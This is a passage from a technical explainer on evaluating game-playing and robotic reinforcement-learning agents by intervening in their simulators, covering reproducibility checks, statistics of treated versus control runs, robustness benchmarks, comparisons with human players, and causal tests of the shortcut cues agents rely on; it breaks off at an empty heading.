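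Some positions obey the rules but make the task impossible. In Breakout, the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball into bricks and knock them out. Tosch and colleagues launched the ball at 72 different angles, and the agent never scored when the ball started out horizontally. The game has no gravity, so the ball bounced between the side walls forever and never reached the bricks or the paddle. Any agent would have scored zero, so this result is due to the game rather than the agent.

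### Another laboratory could repeat the change

"Put the reward in the north" can describe several different changes. The pick-up room has six rows of open squares, so "north" could mean the top row or the upper half, and the reward could be equally likely to land on any of those squares or always land in the middle. An agent might succeed in 10% of runs with the reward in the top row and in 36% with it in the two rows below. Its success rate with a northern reward would then be 10% if "north" means the top row, and about 27% if it means the upper half and all the squares are equally likely. Two laboratories could therefore report different effects of a northern reward because they tested different changes.

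A usable description therefore gives the exact values or the distribution they come from. It also gives the step at which the change begins, whether it happens before or after the agent's observation, and how long it lasts. Duration matters in Pong, for example, where HackAtari keeps rewriting the opponent's vertical position for as long as the ball approaches the agent. If another laboratory wrote the position only once, the opponent would presumably start following the ball again in the next frame.

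The description should also include settings that are not part of the change. If two laboratories use the same altered version of Pong but only one uses repeated actions, they are testing the agent in different games. The Farama Foundation strongly encourages researchers to report this setting.

The best record of a change is often the altered environment itself. In Toybox, a set of games rebuilt by Tosch and colleagues, researchers can export and share a game's configuration. Saving a changed MuJoCo model is harder, because writing it back to the usual text file copies some changes and may omit others. The manual recommends saving the model in binary form, or editing the original model description and recompiling it. Another person can test a written description of the change by building the change from it and comparing the resulting state with the original experimenter's.

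### Ordinary performance is steady and episodes are separate

With a control run, an experimenter can measure the effect of a change even if the agent's ordinary scores drift, but the size of the effect may depend on when the change begins. Suppose an attack always halves the score, and the ordinary score falls from 100 to 60 during a test. The attack lowers the score by 50 points at the start and by 30 at the end. The experimenter can detect this drift by plotting the control scores over time.

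A related assumption is that one episode does not affect the next. This fails if a simulated robot's motor stays warm between episodes or the agent's memory does not reset. A shift in one episode could then lower the scores in later ones, even after the shift has ended. The experimenter can check by running some episodes from a fresh start and comparing their scores with those from episodes run in sequence.

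For the Atari games, Fujimoto and colleagues count each life as an episode, which avoids sudden drops in the plots when a game ends and the accumulated score returns to zero. The player has four lives in Qbert, so 100 games make 400 episodes, and the attack begins at episode 200. But lives within one game are not independent trials. In Breakout, for example, bricks knocked out in one life stay gone in the next, so a good first life leaves fewer bricks for the second.

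This affects the estimate of uncertainty but does not bias the comparison between whole runs. In the extreme case where all four lives in a game have the same score, 400 lives contain no more information than 100 games, and a standard error that treats the lives as independent would be half its correct size. It is safer to calculate one score per game, or one per seed if games within a run also affect one another.

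### What is determinism needed for?

Fujimoto and colleagues list as a weakness that their approach "does not account for non-deterministic environments". This limits what a single run can show, but estimating an average effect does not require a deterministic environment.

Let ω stand for everything random in a run, Y₁(ω) for the return with the change, and Y₀(ω) for the return without it. The experimenter draws a new ω for every run, from the same distribution in both groups, and decides which runs receive the change without regard to ω. Then

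E[Y | treated] − E[Y | control] = E[Y₁(ω)] − E[Y₀(ω)] = E[Y₁(ω) − Y₀(ω)].

The first step holds because the runs are chosen independently of how well they would turn out. The second holds because the difference between two averages equals the average of the differences. Neither step requires two runs with the same ω, so the experimenter can estimate the average effect even if ω never repeats.

For example, an agent succeeds in 300 of 400 control runs and 240 of 400 treated runs, all with separate seeds. The difference is −15 percentage points, with a standard error of about 3.3 points and a 95% confidence interval of roughly −21 to −9. This is good evidence that the change lowers the success rate, even though no treated run has a matching control run.

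It matters that the experimenter assigns the change. In one of DeepMind's maze experiments, the researchers decided at random whether to move the reward to the other end of the corridor. If someone instead watches a run and starts an attack after an unusually good stretch, the score will probably fall even if the attack is harmless, because the good luck was likely to end anyway.

The same reasoning applies to the fixed-seed assumption. Both of its parts concern expected performance, and random assignment also makes them true in a random environment if the expectation covers all possible runs, not just ten chosen seeds. The two groups will then match before the change only on average, so the plots need confidence intervals and the experimenter may need many more runs.

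Random variation from a GPU does not bias the average difference between the groups if its distribution is the same in both. If all the control runs use one type of processor and all the treated runs use another, the difference includes any effect of the hardware. Mixing control and treated runs on each machine avoids this.

Determinism also means that shared seeds can make the estimate more precise, as the variance formula for paired runs showed. A control run can also represent what would have happened in a particular treated run without the change, but this use depends on more than repeatability.

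### The same coin or opposite coins

Three different programs could run a game with two options, A and B, each of which wins half the time. The first program tosses one coin, and both options win on heads. The second also tosses one coin, but A wins on heads and B on tails. The third tosses a separate coin for each option. Someone who plays only one option at a time can't tell the programs apart, but they differ in what would have happened if the player had chosen the other option.

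| How the program decides | Runs in which the options have different outcomes | Average effect of switching | Variance of the difference (win = 1, loss = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One coin, both win on heads | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| A separate coin for each | 50% | 0 | 0.5 |
| One coin, opposite winning sides | 100% | 0 | 1 |

Switching never changes the outcome in the first program and always reverses it in the last. The *coupling* of the noise is how two possible outcomes share their randomness. Every simulator has some coupling, but it may come from an arbitrary detail of the code, such as whether an enemy appears when the random number is below 0.5 or above it. Rerunning the program shows what that program would have done, but another program with the same probabilities might have done something else. Buesing and colleagues proved that any such task can be written as a structural causal model,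 so at least one such model exists, but several may fit equally well.

The coupling matters less when the effect is large. Agent B reached the reward in 96.5% of ordinary tests and in 23.0% of tests with a northern reward. If these percentages are exact, it would succeed either way in at least 96.5 + 23.0 − 100 = 19.5% of runs and at most 23.0%. Moving the reward therefore turned success into failure in between 73.5% and 77.0% of runs, under any coupling. In the coin game, the same calculation gives a range from 0% to 50%, so we can infer almost nothing about individual runs from the two averages.

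Simulation researchers deliberately couple two versions of a simulation by using *common random numbers*, giving both versions the same random numbers for the same events. A shared seed alone does not ensure this, because if one version uses more numbers than the other, later events can receive different numbers. Giving each kind of event its own stream keeps a mismatch in one kind from affecting the others. Buffalo, Pearson and Klein use labelled draws to give every event its own number.

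The experimenter still has to decide which events count as the same in both runs. If the change delays the arrival of a game's third enemy from step 300 to step 340, the enemy's random number could be tied to "third enemy" or to "enemy at step 300". Both labels are sensible, but they may give different counterfactuals for a single run. The average effect is the same under either label, as long as each run on its own still follows the simulator's probabilities.

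Sharing random numbers within a run, however, can change the average. In the power-grid experiment, Fujimoto and colleagues gave all the agents the same seed in each run. If each agent has its own generator, all five draw the same numbers and may make the same random choice at the same moment. Five buildings that increase their power use together strain the grid more than five that do so at different times.

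To study a particular moment in a run without depending on the coupling, the experimenter can save the state just before the change and continue from it many times with new random numbers, half with the change and half without. The agent might reach the reward in 90% of continuations without the change and in 30% with it. The difference is the change's average effect from that exact state. It does not show what would have happened in the original run, but it is often enough to judge how dangerous the change was at that point.

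### Checks before the test

Three checks can catch most of these problems before the real comparison begins.

1. **Make a null intervention.** Run the agent to the step where the change will take place, save everything, restore it, and change nothing. If the real change will overwrite a memory cell, write the cell's existing value back into it, at the same moments and with the same code. Then compare every state, observation, action and reward with those of an uninterrupted control run. In a set-up that claims to be deterministic, they must be identical.
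2. **Compare two untreated groups.** Run the whole experiment, including the statistical analysis, without any change in either group. With shared seeds and exact reproducibility, the difference must be zero. With separate seeds, a 95% confidence interval should include zero about 95 times in 100 repetitions. If it misses zero 20 times, the standard error is probably too small, perhaps because the analysis counts lives as independent trials.
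3. **Log every variable that differs just after the change.** Compare the complete states of the two branches immediately after the change and again one step later.

When the null intervention fails, the first mismatch helps to locate the fault.

| First mismatch | Likely causes |
|---|---|
| The state just after restoring | Something is missing from the saved state, or loading has woken sleeping objects |
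| The agent's action, after identical observations | The agent's memory or random generator, or GPU arithmetic |
| The next state, after identical actions | The environment's random generator, or a missing warm start |
| A tiny difference that grows over many steps | Rounding, or a missing warm start |

If the experimenter cannot remove the fault, they can also save and restore the control run at the same step. Both runs then go through the same disturbance, but the result describes the agent in a slightly disturbed environment.

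The log can detect side effects of the new value, which a null intervention cannot do because it never writes a new value. In the pick-up room, the first comparison should list only the reward's position. If it also lists the agent's position, the program has moved the agent too. More differences may appear one step later, and the experimenter should be able to trace each of them to the moved reward. In Amidar, the second comparison would show the enemy back on its usual path, so the change lasted only one step.

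## Which changes should be tested, and against what should the score be compared?

Once the set-up passes these checks, the experimenter still has to choose a change to test and a score to compare the result with. Comparison with the control run shows how far the score fell, but not why. A capable agent can lose points because the change made the task harder, but a brittle agent can lose just as many even when the change made the task easier.

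### Where a change enters the run

An experimenter can intervene at several points in the exchange between the agent and the simulator.

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Starting state | A robot hand begins in an unusual pose |
| Objects and their properties | The enemies disappear from a game, or the player turns red |
| Dynamics | Gravity is 40% stronger, or the floor is more slippery |
| Observations | A filter blurs the camera image |
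| Executed actions | The motors receive each command 80 milliseconds late |
| Other agents | The opponent in Pong stands still |

The possible explanations for a drop in score depend on which part of the simulation the test changes. Blurring the agent's image doesn't change the simulated world or its rules, so it can harm the agent only through what the agent sees. Stronger gravity changes what any controller could achieve with the same motors, so a lower score may reflect a harder task rather than a weakness in the agent.

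Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish between adding or removing an entity and varying a parameter. In Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road, an experimenter could remove a car or change its speed. The experimenter can change the speed in small steps to find the point at which the agent begins to fail. Removing an entity cannot be done in steps, and it also removes any points the agent earned from that entity.

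Witty and colleagues also sort changed states into three groups by how an agent could reach them. The agent reaches states in the first group through its own play. It never reaches those in the second, although another agent could by ordinary moves. States in the third group can arise only through an intervention. In Breakout, an agent that always clears the left side of the wall never sees a wall with only the right side missing, but another player might produce one, so that state belongs to the second group. A ball of a different colour belongs to the third, because no player can change the ball's colour.

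An agent that fails in a state another agent could reach without intervention might also fail in ordinary play, because an unlucky bounce or a repeated action could lead it there. If a state can be reached only by intervention, failure in it matters mainly when the agent will meet that change in use, or when the experimenter wants to learn what the agent relies on.

### Tools for making changes

Toybox contains new versions of Amidar, Breakout and Space Invaders, whose state a researcher can export, edit and load again. HackAtari instead edits the memory of the original games. In Freeway, for example, memory cells 77 to 86 hold the colours of the cars, so writing zeros there turns every car black (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024, *HackAtari*). Finding the right cell can be difficult. Pong stores the opponent's position in two cells, 21 and 50. Writing to cell 50 achieves nothing because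 the game overwrites it one step later, but writing to cell 21 changes the opponent's behaviour.

Other tools disturb the exchange between the agent and its environment. Robust-Gymnasium, which Gu, Shi and colleagues released in 2025 for control and robotics tasks, can disturb observations, actions, dynamics and rewards, separately or together. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*, add delays and what they call semantic shifts, such as a different camera view or a goal in a new place. Their tool describes each change by its point of entry, the quantity it affects, how it is generated, its size, how often a new value is drawn, an optional schedule and a random seed. How often the value changes matters, for example, because noise that changes at every step may average out, while a sensor error that lasts a whole episode does not.

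A frozen agent no longer learns from rewards, so disturbing the reward signal does not change its behaviour unless its network receives the reward as an input. Chen and colleagues therefore disturb rewards during training and then test the agents in the ordinary environment, which evaluates the training method. Changing the rule for awarding points, however, can change the score even if the agent plays exactly as before.

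The size of a change is easier to interpret relative to the agent's training. For a simulated humanoid robot, Chen and colleagues test conditions inside, at the edge of and beyond a reference training range. For ground friction, for example, the range is 0.2 to 1.1, and the test beyond it uses 0.1.

### Three reasons for a lower score

A score can fall because the task has become harder or impossible, because the agent copes badly with the change, or because less reward is available. Several of these causes can apply at once. If an experimenter removes the enemies from a shooting game, the player is safer but can no longer earn points by shooting them.

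Let A₀ and A₁ be the agent's average scores without and with the change, and let V₀ and V₁ be the best average scores that any agent with the same observations and actions could attain. Then

A₀ − A₁ = (V₀ − V₁) + [(V₁ − A₁) − (V₀ − A₀)].

The first term is the fall in the best attainable score, and the second is the increase in the agent's shortfall from that best score. In the pick-up room, an agent that sees the whole board can walk to the reward wherever it lies, given enough time, so V₀ and V₁ are both 100%. Agent B's fall of 73.5 points when the reward is in the north is therefore entirely in the second term. When Tosch and colleagues launched the ball horizontally in Breakout, V₁ was zero.

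The best attainable score is usually unknown. Chen and colleagues calculated a ceiling of 5.5 goals in 300 steps for one of their mazes from how fast the simulated ball can travel, but nobody can do this for a complicated game. V₁ must still be at least as high as the average score that any comparable agent achieves in the changed environment. We can therefore use the score of a human player or another trained agent to show that the task is still possible and to put a lower limit on the points our agent is missing.

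### The random agent and the scale of scores

A random agent chooses its actions without looking at the game, so its score shows how much reward comes without skill. This amount may change with the environment. In one HackAtari version of Asterix, Blüml and colleagues found that a random agent scored 2,063, compared with 219 in the original game. A PPO agent's score fell from 8,588 to 5,594, a loss of 35%, but its lead over the random agent fell from 8,369 to 3,532, a loss of 58%.

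Blüml and colleagues use this correction throughout. With M for the agent's score, R for the random agent's, and the same subscripts as before, their measure is

performance change = [(M₁ − R₁) − (M₀ − R₀)] / |M₀ − R₀|.

A value of −100% means the agent has become no better than a random one. The measure is unstable when the agent was hardly better than random in the original game. In Bowling, PPO's score rose from 67 to 80 when the pins moved, while the random agent's rose from 63.1 to 90.4, so the formula gives −369%. An earlier study put the random agent's score in the original game at 23.1, which would make the result −124%. PPO is worse than random in the changed game either way, but the percentage depends heavily on which baseline is used.

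Averaging across tasks requires a common scale. Chen and colleagues use

S = 100 (R̄ − R_min) / (R_max − R_min),

where R̄ is the agent's average return and the other two values are fixed reference scores for the task. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the reference scores are −20.27 for a random agent and 3,234.3 for an expert one, so a return of 1,607 gives a score of 50. The top of the scale varies between tasks. In some it is an expert's score or a theoretical maximum, and in others it is the ordinary score of one particular algorithm.

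These reference scores stay the same when the environment changes. Suppose stronger gravity limits the best possible Hopper score to 2,000, and an agent scores 1,607. Its normalised score is still 50, although it would be about 81 on a scale that ended at 2,000. A fixed scale makes scores comparable in size, but a low score could mean either that the agent is brittle or that the task has become harder.

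### What RobustRLlib's tests found

Chen and colleagues compared 20 training algorithms, 14 designed for robustness and six standard. They trained agents with each algorithm, froze them, and tested them under 220 changed conditions, half for online algorithms (which learn by interacting with the environment) and half for offline ones (which learn from recorded data). They used five training seeds and 20 paired test episodes per condition, then sorted the conditions into four levels of severity. For three simulated walking and running robots, the mildest level changed gravity, body shape or motor strength by 10%, and the most severe by 40%.

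The robust algorithms scored higher on average at every level, by 10.3 points at the mildest and 5.1 at the most severe. Both groups' scores fell as the changes grew, but because the scale is fixed, part of this decline may come from harder tasks. The gap between the groups is better evidence, since both faced the same conditions, but its narrowing is also ambiguous. If the severe changes halved every score, a gap of 10.3 points would shrink to about 5.2 even though both groups had lost the same share of their scores.

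An algorithm's purpose did not reliably predict its strengths. In a second set of tests on Hopper, an algorithm that trains agents against disturbed observations did best when either the observations or the actions changed. An algorithm that varies the physics during training did best under changed dynamics and delayed actions. Robust online algorithms generally improved more on their standard counterparts than robust offline algorithms did.

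Chen and colleagues also combined several changes and found that those to the dynamics reduced performance the most, both for Hopper and for a robot arm that pushes an object. This ranking depends on the size of each change. In the pushing task, joint damping varied from 0.02 to 1,800 times its normal value, while the noise added to each sensor reading was only an eighth of that reading's usual spread. Some of the damping values may have made the task impossible, so the result does not show that dynamics generally matter more than observations.

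The size of a change to the input is also a poor predictor of how much performance falls. In a test of a model that controls two robot arms from camera images, the strongest blur altered the images by 13% and reduced performance to a third of its ordinary level. A change in brightness that altered the images about seven times as much had almost no effect on performance. Under the strongest change in gravity, the model kept 95% of its performance.

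*OmniPiano* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which simulated robot hands play the piano, gives another ranking of which changes do the most harm. Disturbed actions and starting poses harmed PPO most, while friction and gravity usually mattered less. However, Xu and colleagues report periodic evaluations, so part of the difference may come from what PPO learned rather than from how a frozen agent responded.

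The choice of measure can also change how algorithms compare. Two of Chen and colleagues' algorithms both scored about 99.6% at opening a drawer under changed conditions, but one kept strain on the robot's joints within the permitted limit in 84% of episodes and the other in none.

### An agent trained in the changed environment

Training another agent on a changed task can show whether the task is learnable. Delfosse and colleagues did this with PPO, training each agent for 10 million frames and averaging over three seeds. They also tested at least three people on each game.

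| Change | PPO, ordinary game | Same agents, changed game | PPO trained on the changed game | People, changed game | Random agent, changed game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still after returning the ball | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −12.2 | −20.1 |
| Boxing: player can use only one arm | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | −12.8 | −10.8 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 6,149 | 135 |
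| Frostbite: ice blocks stay still | 313 | 265 | 991 | 29,360 | 59 |
| Kangaroo: no enemies | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 12,200 | 0 |
| Donkey Kong: no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 | 50,000 | 0 |

Let T₁ be the score of the agent trained on the changed game. The original agent's loss then splits into two parts:

A₀ − A₁ = (A₀ − T₁) + (T₁ − A₁).

The first part is how much lower this training method scores on the changed game than on the original, and the second is how much the original agent loses by not having trained on the changed game. In Pong, the loss of 28.6 points splits into −2.1 and 30.7. The changed game is no harder for PPO to learn, so the whole loss comes from using a policy learned in the original game. In Boxing, the parts are 8.7 and 80.3. Having one arm is a small handicap for an agent that trains with it, even though the human players scored slightly below the random agent.

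Kangaroo shows the limits of this reference. The player controls a mother kangaroo who climbs towards her joey and can punch monkeys for points on the way. Without the monkeys, PPO scores zero even if it trains on that version, so under the formula, the whole loss of 1,838 points is attributed to the game. But the human players scored 12,200, so the changed game offers plenty of reward. PPO never finds it, probably because it has to get a long way by trial and error before it receives any points.

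An agent trained on the test condition may score lower than one that was not. In *The Indoor-Training Effect*, Bono, Madan and colleagues (2025) added random noise to the rules that determine a game's next state. They trained some agents with the noise and others without it, then tested both on the noisy games. In some variants of Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout, the agents trained without noise did better.

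In such a case T₁ − A₁ is negative, but unfamiliarity with the noise may still keep the original agent far below the best attainable score. Noise can make a task harder to learn as well as harder to perform, so the agent trained with it may have learned less. An experimenter can guard against this by training reference agents in several ways, with and without the change, and using the highest score as the lower limit for V₁.

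### The comparison with human players

Blüml and colleagues made the largest comparison of this kind in their 2025 study. They tested agents trained with six widely used algorithms and several agents that receive lists or maps of on-screen objects. Most agents trained for 200 million frames, though some of the object-based ones trained for only 40 million. The tests covered 17 games and 32 variations, most of them meant to make the game simpler. Each agent played 30 episodes of each version, ten on each of three seeds.

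For the human comparison, the researchers chose 15 games and one variation of each in which most agents did badly but people were expected to cope. They recruited players online and kept data from 128 of the 160 who completed the study. Each person practised the ordinary version of a game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes as a test, and then played the variation for 15 minutes. Players received £7 plus a score-based bonus of up to £3.

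Human performance rose strongly in 11 games and noticeably in two more. It fell slightly in Bank Heist and clearly in Ms. Pac-Man. The agents' scores mostly fell, often to the level of random play. The table shows eight of the 15 games, with arrows pointing from the ordinary game to the variation.

| Change | PPO | IMPALA | People | Random agent, changed game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout: paddle and ball turn red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8.4 → 10.3 | 1.0 |
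| Boxing: player turns red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −2.8 → −0.9 | 1.1 |
| Freeway: all cars stop | 31 → 7.6 | 33 → 35 | 17.7 → 35.8 | 0.5 |
| Pong: opponent stands still | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15.2 → −12.2 | −20.6 |
| Kangaroo: no enemies | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 | 0 |
| Seaquest: no enemies | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 | 2,626 → 12,192 | 0 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 | 202 |
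| Space Invaders: shields move three pixels | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 | 126 |

IMPALA, an algorithm that gathers experience from many copies of a game at once, held up better than the other pixel-based agents. It lost more than half its performance in ten of the 15 games, but its average over all the variations stayed above human level. The human scores come from professional game testers playing the original games, because they never played the variations. In the altered Asterix, even the random agent scores 2,063 points, more than the 1,720 listed for a professional on the original. Blüml and colleagues average only the middle half of the results, which limits the influence of such extreme cases. They also ran IMPALA on a separate machine with different software, so its advantage may not come entirely from the algorithm.

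SCoBots, which uses decision trees to choose its moves from descriptions of objects, lost about 20% overall, the smallest loss of any agent, but it started from a lower score in some games. In ordinary Breakout, neither of the two agents that receive such descriptions scored above 40, while pixel-based PPO scored 391. SCoBots' tolerance of new colours is also partly built in, because the descriptions give each object's type and position and are barely affected by a change of colour.

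A few agents scored higher in the changed games. In StarGunner, a shooting game, DQN's score rose from 59,269 to 235,031 when the flying enemies stayed still, presumably because they were easier to hit. PPO's score in the same variation fell from 29,288 to 4,244.

### If people cope, has the agent learned the wrong thing?

Blüml and colleagues argue that the variations are no harder than the original games because people maintain their scores in them. They conclude that the agents must have relied on shortcuts, which are cues that correlate with success but aren't what the task is about. The human results support the claim that many of the changed games remain playable, but the rest of the argument is weaker.

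The players always played the variation last, after up to half an hour of practice on the ordinary game. Some of their improvement may come from that practice, and no group played the ordinary game a second time to show how much. They also had 15 minutes to adapt to the variation, while the agents were frozen. Each player's result summarises all the games in that period, so it measures learning as well as the ability to cope with something new. The scores from each player's first game on the variation would be a fairer comparison.

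In some games the human scores are too low to be useful. In Boxing, the players scored below the random agent in both versions, yet the performance-change formula gives a gain of about 53%. With only about eight people per game, the estimates are also imprecise. The confidence intervals for the two versions overlap in nine of the 15 games, although a paired analysis might still detect a change because the same people played both.

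A change that makes a task easier for beginners can also lower the score an expert can reach. In Kangaroo, people scored 2,431 without the enemies, so the PPO agent missed at least that many points. The agent scored 13,525 in the ordinary game. But nobody has shown that so many points are available without monkeys to punch, so the rest of its loss could be due to their absence.

It is also unclear what "wrong" means in this game. Blüml and colleagues describe agents in Kangaroo as misaligned because they fight enemies instead of rescuing the joey. But the game awards points for punching, and training maximises points. A human player would assume the game is about a mother reaching her child, but the agent has only the score and may have learned exactly what the reward encouraged. Delfosse and colleagues' PPO agents failed at this version even when they had trained on it, so a habit acquired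 in the ordinary game cannot fully explain the failure.

A drop in score is the strongest evidence of a fault in the agent when the change cannot lower the best attainable score. In Breakout, turning the paddle and ball red doesn't change how the ball moves or how many points a brick is worth. PPO's score fell from 391 to 4 after this change, but it was 413 when all the bricks were turned red instead. The PPO agents saw greyscale images while people saw colours, so the experimenter should check that a red ball still stands out in grey. If it does, the 387-point loss can be attributed to the agent without comparing its score with anyone else's.

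## What does the agent's response reveal about the cues it relies on?

The PPO agent that failed at Breakout with a red paddle and ball must depend on their colour, but its score does not show what it used the colour for. To identify the cue behind an agent's choices, an experimenter has to separate cues that occurred together in training and see which one the agent follows.

### The floor or the reward

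*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* does this in a T-shaped maze with a floor of either grass or sand. The agent walks up a corridor and turns left or right, and a reward lies at one of the two ends. Reaching either end finishes the episode. The two-maze agent trained only on sand with the reward on the left and grass with the reward on the right, so the floor always showed where the reward was. The four-maze agent trained on all four combinations of floor and reward location.

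The researchers decided at random whether to move the reward to the other end without changing the floor. They also changed the floor at random to measure its effect on the agents' choices. The table gives the estimated probabilities.

| Test | Two-maze agent | Four-maze agent |
|---|---|---|
| Usual pairing, reward on the left: agent goes left | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Usual pairing, reward on the right: agent goes right | 0.987 | 0.996 |
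| Researchers put the reward on the left: agent goes left | 0.536 | 0.996 |
| Researchers put the reward on the right: agent goes right | 0.473 | 0.996 |
| Researchers lay grass: agent goes left | 0.996 | 0.515 |
| Researchers lay sand: agent goes right | 0.987 | 0.497 |

These are Bayesian estimates that start from a flat prior, so even a perfect record gives a figure below 1. After 250 successes in 250 runs, for example, the estimate is 251/252, or 0.996.

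With the usual pairing of floor and reward, the two agents are almost indistinguishable. When the reward moves independently of the floor, the two-maze agent finds the reward only about half the time. The last two rows show that the floor almost completely determines which way this agent turns, so it is not turning at random, although random turns would find the reward equally often. The four-maze agent follows the reward, so with a given floor it turns left about as often as the reward is on the left.

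(The floor results show the two-maze agent going left on grass, although the paper's description of its training pairs grass with the right. One of the labels is presumably the wrong way round, which does not affect the conclusion.)

### Why ordinary runs are not enough

Let R be the side with the reward, F the floor and T the end the agent chooses. In ordinary runs,

P(T = left | R = left) = Σ_f P(T = left | F = f, R = left) P(F = f | R = left).

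With the pairing as described, a left-hand reward always comes with sand, so only the sand term counts. The probability after somebody places the reward on the left is

P(T = left | do(R = left)) = Σ_f P(T = left | F = f, R = left) P(F = f).

This is the *adjustment formula*. It differs from the first equation only in the last factor, which weights each floor by its overall frequency and so removes the association between floor and reward. It is valid here because, in the researchers' causal model, whatever pairs the reward with the floor can affect the agent's choice only through the reward and the floor.

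If both floors are equally common, an agent that follows only the floor scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, and one that follows the reward scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1. The two-maze agent scored 0.536 and 0.473, close to what an agent that follows only the floor would score. Its two scores add up to 1.009, and those of a floor-following agent would add up to exactly 1, so the small differences from 0.5 probably come from slightly unequal numbers of runs on each floor.

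The formula cannot turn ordinary records alone into a causal effect, because it requires P(T = left | F = grass, R = left), and ordinary runs never combine grass with a left-hand reward. As with agent B's northern rewards, the simulator has to produce the missing case. Even if 1% of runs broke the pairing, 1,000 records would contain only about five with grass and a left-hand reward, and a success rate estimated from five runs can have a standard error of 22 percentage points.

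Moving the reward showed that the two-maze agent was not using it. The researchers had to suspect the floor and test it separately to find out what the agent used instead. They warn that finding the misleading cue can be much harder than noticing that the agent doesn't use the intended one.

### A wall instead of a memory

In another of the paper's mazes, the agent needs information it saw several steps earlier. A tile at the start of a wide corridor shows where the reward is, with grass for left and sand for right. The agent sees only the squares next to it, so the tile is out of view by the time it has to turn. The researchers tested one agent with memory in its network and one without.

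Both agents nearly always found the reward. The one without memory could do this by moving to the correct side of the corridor as soon as it saw the tile, then following the wall as a reminder of which side to take. The researchers could not see this in ordinary runs, because the agent with memory also walked on the reward's side. So they pushed each agent to the opposite wall after three steps.

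| Tile and push | Finds the reward, with memory | Finds the reward, without memory |
|---|---|---|
| Grass, no push | 0.996 | 0.990 |
| Sand, no push | 0.996 | 0.977 |
| Grass, pushed to the right | 0.996 | 0.107 |
| Sand, pushed to the left | 0.996 | 0.004 |

The agent without memory almost always turned the wrong way, because it followed whichever wall it was next to. An agent that had simply lost its way would have turned correctly about half the time. The result is also a check on the method, because this agent's network had nowhere to store the cue and a working test should detect its dependence on position, as this one did.

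### The opponent in Pong

DeepMind's researchers deliberately built misleading cues into their mazes, whereas Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found an unplanned one in Pong while inspecting SCoBots, the agents that choose their moves with a decision tree. As they report in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, in the position they examined, the tree compared the heights of the agent's and opponent's paddles and made little use of the ball.

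An agent can use the opponent's paddle to track the ball because the game makes the opponent follow the ball up and down with a small delay. The researchers let a random agent play for 100,000 frames and recorded the positions in every tenth frame. The correlation between the heights of the ball and the opponent was 99.6%. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the opponent's paddle may be a more reliable signal than the ball itself.

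The researchers then made the opponent invisible, but it kept playing as before. In ordinary Pong, SCoBots had averaged 17.2 points and agents that play from the screen image had averaged 16.4. The maximum score is 21, and a random agent scores −20.7. With the opponent hidden, both kinds of agent fell to about the level of random play.

Hiding the opponent in Pong does not change the rules, so it could lower the best attainable score only if players need to see the opponent. Delfosse and colleagues tested whether they do by removing the opponent from the list of objects that SCoBots receive and retraining them. The new agents averaged 17.5 points in ordinary Pong and could also play when the opponent was invisible. The remaining objects therefore provided enough information to play well, but the original agents had not learned to rely on them alone.

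Freezing the opponent after it returns the ball has a similar effect on PPO, although PPO still scored above the random agent in the HackAtari tests. This may be because the frozen paddle stays at the height where it hit the ball, which is still the right height to meet a ball that travels straight across. IMPALA's performance dropped only slightly when Blüml and colleagues froze the opponent, so training on Pong does not make every agent equally dependent on this cue.

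### Testing saliency maps by intervention

Before the researchers hid the opponent, the image-based agents seemed to be using sensible information. A *saliency map* colours each part of an image according to how strongly it influences the network's output, and the maps for these agents highlighted both paddles and the ball. Such maps show where the network is sensitive but not how it uses the information there, so a highlighted ball does not establish that the agent is tracking it.

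In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined how researchers use saliency maps. Of the 90 papers they searched, 11 used the maps as evidence for claims about agents, making 46 such claims in total. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

Atrey and colleagues then tested three plausible explanations on agents trained with A2C, using the rebuilt games in Toybox. The first concerned Breakout, where a player can knock a tunnel through the bricks and send the ball behind them. The tunnel was bright on the saliency map, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the bright patch should follow the tunnel when it moves. When the researchers shifted the bricks sideways, the patch faded or brightened depending on the direction of the shift. Moving the ball and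 paddle along with the bricks did not restore the original pattern, so the brightness depended on the tunnel's position on the screen. This is evidence against the usual reading of the map, but the researchers did not measure where the agent sent the ball.

The second test did measure performance. In Amidar, the maze game, the score displayed on the screen was often as bright on the map as the player's own figure. The agent might have been using the score to tell how far through a memorised route it was. The researchers altered the displayed number in four ways:

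- They reset it to zero every 5 to 20 steps.
- They replaced it with a random number every 5 to 20 steps.
- They fixed it for the whole game.
- They started it at 3,000 and made it count down.

The agent collected less reward, usually because it died earlier, and the size of the drop depended on the type of change. The saliency of the score hardly changed, so an agent can perform quite differently while its saliency map stays nearly the same. Correlations between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, and only one was statistically significant.

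In the third test, enemies in Amidar seemed to become brighter as they approached the player, which would be consistent with the agent watching for nearby enemies. Measurements over 1,000 frames showed no consistent relationship between distance and brightness for the five enemies. When the researchers moved the enemies nearer or farther away, the correlations between distance and brightness were between −0.06 and 0.04.

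Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting explanations but cannot confirm them. Most maps already involve a kind of intervention, because the software alters some pixels, for example by blurring them, and measures how the output changes. But this tests one decision at a time, often on an image the game could never produce. To test a claim about tunnels or enemies, an experimenter has to change them in the game itself.

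### When does a fall point to a shortcut?

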